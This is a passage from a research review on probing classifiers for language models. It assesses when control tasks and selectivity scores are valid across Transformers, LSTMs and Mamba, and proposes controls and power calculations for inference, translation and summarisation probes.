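A larger difficulty is that Mamba has one matrix for each channel in each layer. *LaTIM* (2025) gives the example of a model with 370 million parameters, 48 layers and 1,024 channels, which makes 49,152 matrices, compared with 144 attention heads in BERT-base. With so many matrices, the five highest-ranked are much more likely to include some that scored well by luck, so the ranking would need testing on fresh sentences. Mamba-2 has fewer heads, but *LaTIM* notes that it is still unclear how to combine them into a single score for each layer.

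The formula also leaves out the short convolution that each Mamba layer applies to its input before the state update. In the small models of *Refit the Probe*, this convolution mixes four neighbouring positions. Removing it lowered accuracy by 12.6 points on *S*₃ and 6.8 on parity, with no significant effect on Dyck. Information about a subject immediately before its verb could reach the verb's vector through the convolution alone, and a ranking based only on the derived weights would miss that link.

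## What a convincing experiment would have to show

Researchers have run controls on nearly every model and task described so far, but several of these controls could not have exposed a problem if there was one. A control that works in a new setting should meet four conditions. A probe must be able to learn it. It must give the right answer where the researcher already knows the answer. Scores corrected by it must predict something measured independently better than uncorrected scores do. And its result must hold when the researcher redraws the random labels or retrains the model. None of the studies described so far reports checks of all four.

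### Whether a probe can learn the control

A low control score is reassuring only if a probe that memorises would have scored higher. The researcher can check this by calculating the control ceiling and then training an oversized probe, such as an MLP with 1,000 hidden units. If the oversized probe and the small one both do about as well on the control task as always guessing the most common label, the control has failed.

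If the ceiling is high but even the oversized probe scores badly, either the representation doesn't reveal the feature that determines the random labels, or the probe can't fit such irregular labels, as may happen when word lengths are given random labels. Training a probe to predict the feature directly shows which explanation is right.

The way researchers split their data can also make a control impossible to learn. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) probed sentence representations for tense and number, and put each word that carries these properties in only one part of the data. This prevents the probe from relying on memorised words but, as in the letter-counting study, also prevents it from beating chance on a word-type control. A researcher who wants both safeguards needs two splits: one with shared words, to measure how much the probe can memorise,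 and one without, for the final result.

### Cases with a known answer

Suppose a researcher has built three sets of vectors by hand and has a powerful part-of-speech probe. The illustrative figures below assume that word identity alone is enough to predict 90 per cent of the real tags, the control ceiling is 97 per cent, and a word's tag alone is enough to predict 30 per cent of the control labels.

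| What the vectors hold | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word identity only | 90 | 97 | −7 |
| Tag only | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Word identity and tag | 100 | 97 | 3 |

Selectivity is negative when the vectors hold only word identity and very high when they hold only the tag, as it should be. But when they hold both, selectivity is only 3, even though the tag is fully present, so low selectivity doesn't show that a property is absent. Conditional probing, which compares the probe with one that sees only word identity, correctly detects the tag, with a gain of 10 points. Trained language models usually carry both kinds of information, so low selectivity should be treated as inconclusive.

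Researchers can build test cases for a control task inside working models. *Tracr* (2023) converts human-readable programs into Transformer weights, so the researcher knows what the model computes. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) provides 121 programs with matching weights. One program could store each word's tag, and another could store only the word. The control task fails if it leads to the same conclusion about both models.

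Tracr produces only Transformers. For an LSTM or Mamba, a researcher could adapt interchange intervention training, one of the methods that *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists for creating models with a known explanation. This method swaps parts of a model's internal state between inputs during training and adjusts the weights until each swap changes the output as it would in a chosen program. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns that findings on compiled Transformers may not carry over to naturally trained ones, so a control that passes on such models still needs testing on ordinary ones.

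It is hard to guarantee that a property is absent from an ordinary model's representations. Ravichander and colleagues trained models on natural language inference using only sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Yet a probe of a bidirectional LSTM that averages its states identified tense with 82.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.9 per cent for a model trained on the same amount of unrestricted data and 50 per cent for guessing.

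Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues trained on the full data but started from random word vectors, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent, which is still above chance. A model may therefore encode a property that its training task never required. If the property's score on such a model stays high under a control, that may be the correct result.

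In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) use a cleaner case, probing 25 Transformers for grammaticality with pairs such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". The sentences are identical through "dogs", so the state of a left-to-right model at that word contains no information about which verb form will follow. Probes at such positions scored within 3 points of probes trained on shuffled labels. Li and Kim therefore counted a probe at other positions as successful only if it scored significantly higher than the shuffled-label probe and at least 5 points above it. The check would work just as well on an LSTM or Mamba, but not on BERT, which reads the whole sentence at once.

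They also subtract from each vector the average vector for the same token, to remove word identity. This step could also test the 2019 control. After the subtraction, every word type has the same average vector, so a linear probe should do little better than always guessing the most common control label. If the probe's control score stays high, the control measures something other than word identity.

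### Predicting something independent

A control can work well on constructed cases and still not improve conclusions about real models. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* found that syntax probes failed to predict how well 32 Transformers did on BLiMP's sentence pairs, which leaves a lot of room for improvement.

Two of the three syntax probes are structural probes, one of which is limited to rotating and rescaling the vectors. The third picks each word's head. A control probe estimates how similar two words are according to GloVe, which gives each word the same vector in every context. It compares only words with the same part of speech, so it should reflect the general quality of a model's vectors rather than syntax. The table shows how well each probe predicted overall accuracy on BLiMP. Adjusted *R*² is roughly the share of the variation between models that the probe score accounts for.

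| Probe | *p*-value | Adjusted *R*² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Structural | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Structural, rotation and rescaling only | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control, on the structural probe's layers | 0.165 | 0.032 |
| Control, on the head-word probe's layers | 0.031 | 0.117 |

The only significant predictor is a probe with no syntactic content, and its effect is very small. For individual phenomena, both structural probes predicted anaphor agreement, with an adjusted *R*² of 0.268 and 0.364. The control probe did not, but it predicted accuracy on irregular word forms about as well (0.299), so a match between a probe and a single phenomenon is weak evidence.

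The comparison across models isn't very sensitive. With 32 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be significant, and the structural probe's result corresponds to about 0.28. But comparisons within each model gave a similar result. For four difficult sets of sentence pairs, the study checked whether the probe found the link that matters, such as the one between subject and verb. In three of the four sets, for most models, the probe's success or failure at finding the link matched the model's success or failure on the sentence pair only 40 to 60 per cent of the time. Two unrelated tests that each succeed 60 per cent of the time would agree in 52 per cent of cases.

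A useful control should close some of this gap. Researchers could test that on the same 32 models by using selectivity rather than probe accuracy to predict BLiMP scores for models left out of the fit. If selectivity predicts the scores no better than raw accuracy does, the control has failed for this purpose. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* instead relied on the 2019 finding that linear and bilinear probes are selective, although the default bilinear probe was not very selective on ELMo's dependency edges. The 2019 control for edges would also need a small change, such as replacing "attach to self" with "attach to the root", because a word can't be its own head in the head-word probe.

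But behaviour is not always a fair test, because a model can hold information it doesn't use. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the last layer found the right answer in 73.9 per cent of the trials that the model got wrong, compared with about 2 per cent for guessing. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that simple probes can read the first digit of a correct sum with over 90 per cent accuracy, and concludes that models encode correct sums even when they answer wrongly. The probes don't seem to be adding the numbers themselves, since they could read those numbers from early layers but the sum only from deeper ones.

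Li and Kim found a related mismatch in grammar. They compared how often a probe identified the grammatical sentence in a BLiMP pair with how often the model gave that sentence the higher probability. Depending on the model, the probe did up to 13.4 points worse or 6.9 points better than the model's probabilities, and it tended to come out ahead in larger models. For some grammatical phenomena, the probe did better in nearly every model. Li and Kim conclude that the two measures are complementary, so a weak correlation between them doesn't prove that the probe is wrong.

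Intervening on the model has the same limitation. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) proposes steering a model along the direction a probe has found and counting how often its output flips. The paper would treat high probe accuracy with few flips as evidence that the probe has learned a quirk of the dataset, but a model that holds the information without using it would produce the same result.

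The corrected scores should be tested against an independent outcome that matches the claim. A control task is meant to remove credit for memorised words, so the corrected scores should predict how well a probe does on words missing from its training data. Ma and colleagues ran a similar test on attention heads, using rare word pairs. If the claim is that the model uses the property, the corrected scores should instead predict the effects of removing that information, which is called ablation.

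*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) separates these claims. It used a probe on a 70-billion-parameter model to predict what kind of response the model would give to a prompt, and reached a balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across classes) of 0.866. The same kind of probe reached 0.72 on a one-billion-parameter model that had not produced the responses. If guessing scores 0.50, about 60 per cent of the first probe's improvement over guessing could come from the prompt alone. The study then changed the larger model's representation directly, because the probe could not show that the information drives the response.

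### Redrawn labels and new training runs

A single set of random labels can favour one probe by accident. All tokens of a word type share one label, so the probe tends to get them all right or all wrong. In an extreme case, if a probe learned the label for "the" in one draw but not in another, its control score would differ by about 5 points, because "the" makes up roughly 5 per cent of English text. Adding more test sentences doesn't remove this variation, so the researcher has to draw new labels and train the probe again.

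Li and Kim ran each probe 100 times on different random subsets of the training sentences and compared the results with probes trained on shuffled labels. *From Behavior to Mechanism* compared its real result with 200 shuffled runs. If none of the 200 runs matches the real score, the *p*-value is 1/201, or about 0.005, and a lower value would require more shuffles. Both checks show that a probe beats chance. To show that a difference in selectivity is stable, a researcher would also need to repeat the 2019 control with new labels for each word type.

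Two language models that differ only in their initial random weights can also give different results. If a Transformer is more selective than an LSTM with one pair of seeds and less selective with another, the experiment has not shown a general difference between the architectures. An average can hide such reversals, so a paper should report the result for each seed.

### A control for natural language inference

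Natural language inference is one of three tasks that Ma and colleagues did not test. A model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Whole pairs don't repeat, so a control task has to assign its random labels to something that does repeat, such as single words. Some words reveal the correct answer. For example, "nobody" may appear mostly in hypotheses that contradict their premises.

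A researcher could build the control in three steps:

1. For each hypothesis, pick the word that is most strongly associated with one of the three answers in the training data.
2. Draw one random answer for each of these cue words, keeping the answers as common as they are in the real task.
3. Relabel every pair according to its cue word and train the same probe again.

If most held-out hypotheses have a cue word that also occurs in training, the ceiling is high and the control is learnable in principle. To find out how much the cue words help, the researcher should also predict the most common real answer for each cue word.

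This control would miss shortcuts that involve both sentences. For example, a hypothesis that repeats most of the premise's words may be more likely to follow from it, whatever its cue word. The control would also miss a shortcut that the model itself has learned. A model trained on inference might encode "nobody" as a signal for contradiction, which the probe could read without memorising anything. Selectivity would be high even though the model was not comparing the two sentences. Test pairs in which each cue word occurs equally often with all three answers would expose this shortcut.

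### Controls for translation and summarisation

A translation system outputs text, so the researcher first has to choose a discrete property to probe. Verb tense is a reasonable choice. Ravichander and colleagues cite earlier work that extracted tense from the encoder, the part of the system that processes the source text, and found that some tense information may be lost when the system produces the translation.

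The French tense used to translate an English past-tense verb depends on context. "She read the letter" can become "Elle a lu la lettre", for a completed action, or "Elle lisait la lettre", for one in progress. A probe could read the encoder's vector for "read" and predict which of these tenses the reference translation uses. As a shortcut, it could guess the tense from the verb alone, because verbs like "know" more often describe a state than a completed action. The control would give each English verb one random tense, shared by all its forms.

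A control task with only two tenses has a narrower range of possible scores than one with 45 tags. If the more common tense accounts for 60 per cent of cases and 98 per cent of test verbs also occur in training, control scores can range only from about 60 to 99 per cent.

The control could miss time expressions such as "every day" and "suddenly", which also indicate the tense. A second control could assign random tenses to those. Neither control would resolve the problem of sentences for which both translations are acceptable and the label reflects the translator's taste. If the probe reads the part of the system that produces the French, it must do so before the verb phrase begins, because the auxiliary "a" already shows which tense was chosen.

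For summarisation, a suitable property is whether a sentence of the source ends up in the summary. The probe would read the model's state at the end of each sentence. Position is the obvious shortcut, since news articles tend to put the main points first, and plain accuracy would obscure most of what a probe can gain from it. Suppose an article has 20 sentences, and each of the first three has a 60 per cent chance of being in the summary, while each of the others has a 10 per cent chance. Always answering "no" is right 82.5 per cent of the time. Answering "yes" for the first three sentences and "no" for the rest raises accuracy to only 85.5 per cent, but raises balanced accuracy from 50 to about 72 per cent.

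The best control here is probably the within-position shuffle from the chain-of-thought study, with labels shuffled among sentences at the same position in different articles. If a probe scores no higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, its accuracy reflects only position.

This control might not account for sentence length, the number of names in a sentence, or words that recur throughout the article. Labels from human summaries test whether the model represents what people consider important, and labels from the model's own summaries test whether its state predicts what it will write, though neither kind of label shows whether the summary is accurate.

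### A Transformer, an LSTM and Mamba compared

To test whether a control works across architectures, a researcher could train a Transformer, an LSTM and a Mamba model on the same text with the same tokeniser. All three would read from left to right and produce vectors of the same width, say 768 numbers. The number of layers could vary to keep the parameter counts about equal. With equal widths, a linear probe would have the same number of weights for every model, which wasn't the case when Durrani and colleagues compared ELMo with its Transformer counterpart.

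The models may still learn at different rates, so the researcher should compare them at the end of training and also at the points where they predict text equally well. For Mamba, the researcher should probe the vector in the residual stream after a block has added its output.

The experiment should include part-of-speech tagging, where the 2019 control is best understood, and semantic tagging, which goes beyond syntax. Five training seeds per architecture and ten sets of random labels would require 150 control probes for each task and layer, most of them small and quick to train. All the models should receive the same ten sets of labels.

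The following calculation is an illustration, not a result. Suppose there are 2,000 held-out items, real accuracy is 0.85 and control accuracy is 0.60. If every item is independent, and so are the two accuracies, the standard errors are

real: √(0.85 × 0.15 / 2,000) = 0.8 points

control: √(0.60 × 0.40 / 2,000) = 1.1 points

selectivity: √(0.8² + 1.1²) = 1.4 points

The standard error of the difference in selectivity between two such models is √2 times larger, or about 1.9 points. The 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times that, or about 3.8 points. A smaller gap, such as a selectivity of 25 for the Transformer and 22 for Mamba, would not be distinguishable from zero.

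A true gap of 3.8 points would also go undetected about half the time. The gap would have to be about 5.4 points for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Shrinking the margin to 2 points would take about 7,100 items.

Assuming independence understates the uncertainty in the control score, because a probe tends to be right or wrong on tokens of the same type together. Suppose each type occurs five times in the test set and the results for its tokens have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the control score then triples, and the margin for the gap rises from 3.8 to about 5.7 points. But all the models are tested on the same items, and if their errors tend to occur on the same ones, the estimated gap between them is more precise than the formula implies. Resampling whole word types, with all models' results kept together, would account for both effects.

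More test items can't make up for too few training runs. If selectivity varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, five seeds per architecture would give a margin of error of about 4.4 points even with an unlimited test set.

A gap that exceeds the margin may still reflect only how easily a probe can read word identity from each model. The researcher should therefore report both accuracies and the gain over a probe that sees only word identity.

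The deciding test would use words missing from the probe's training data. The control works for an architecture if, among results from that architecture, selectivity predicts accuracy on those words better than raw accuracy does. If this holds for the Transformers but not for the LSTMs or Mambas, the control hasn't carried over to the other architectures. Five models per architecture are too few for a reliable correlation, so the researcher would need to include different layers, probes and stages of training, and treat results from the same model as related.

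### What each view predicts

Together, these experiments would also test the three views on whether control tasks work beyond syntax and Transformers. The views differ most on whole-sentence tasks and comparisons between architectures.

| View | What it predicts | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The recipe works for any model and task | Random labels for each word or sentence pass all four tests on the Transformer, the LSTM and Mamba, and on inference, translation and summarisation | Even an oversized probe scores at chance on the control, or the control gives the wrong answer on a constructed case in one architecture |
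| Every task needs its own control | Controls built on cue words, verbs or sentence position predict accuracy on balanced test data better than the default control does | The default control predicts that accuracy just as well, without anyone having to identify a shortcut |
| Control tasks do not isolate the probe | The same probe gets different control scores on models that represent the property equally well, and selectivity predicts accuracy on new words no better than raw accuracy | Control scores stay about the same across such models, and selectivity predicts accuracy on new words better than both raw accuracy and the gain over word identity |
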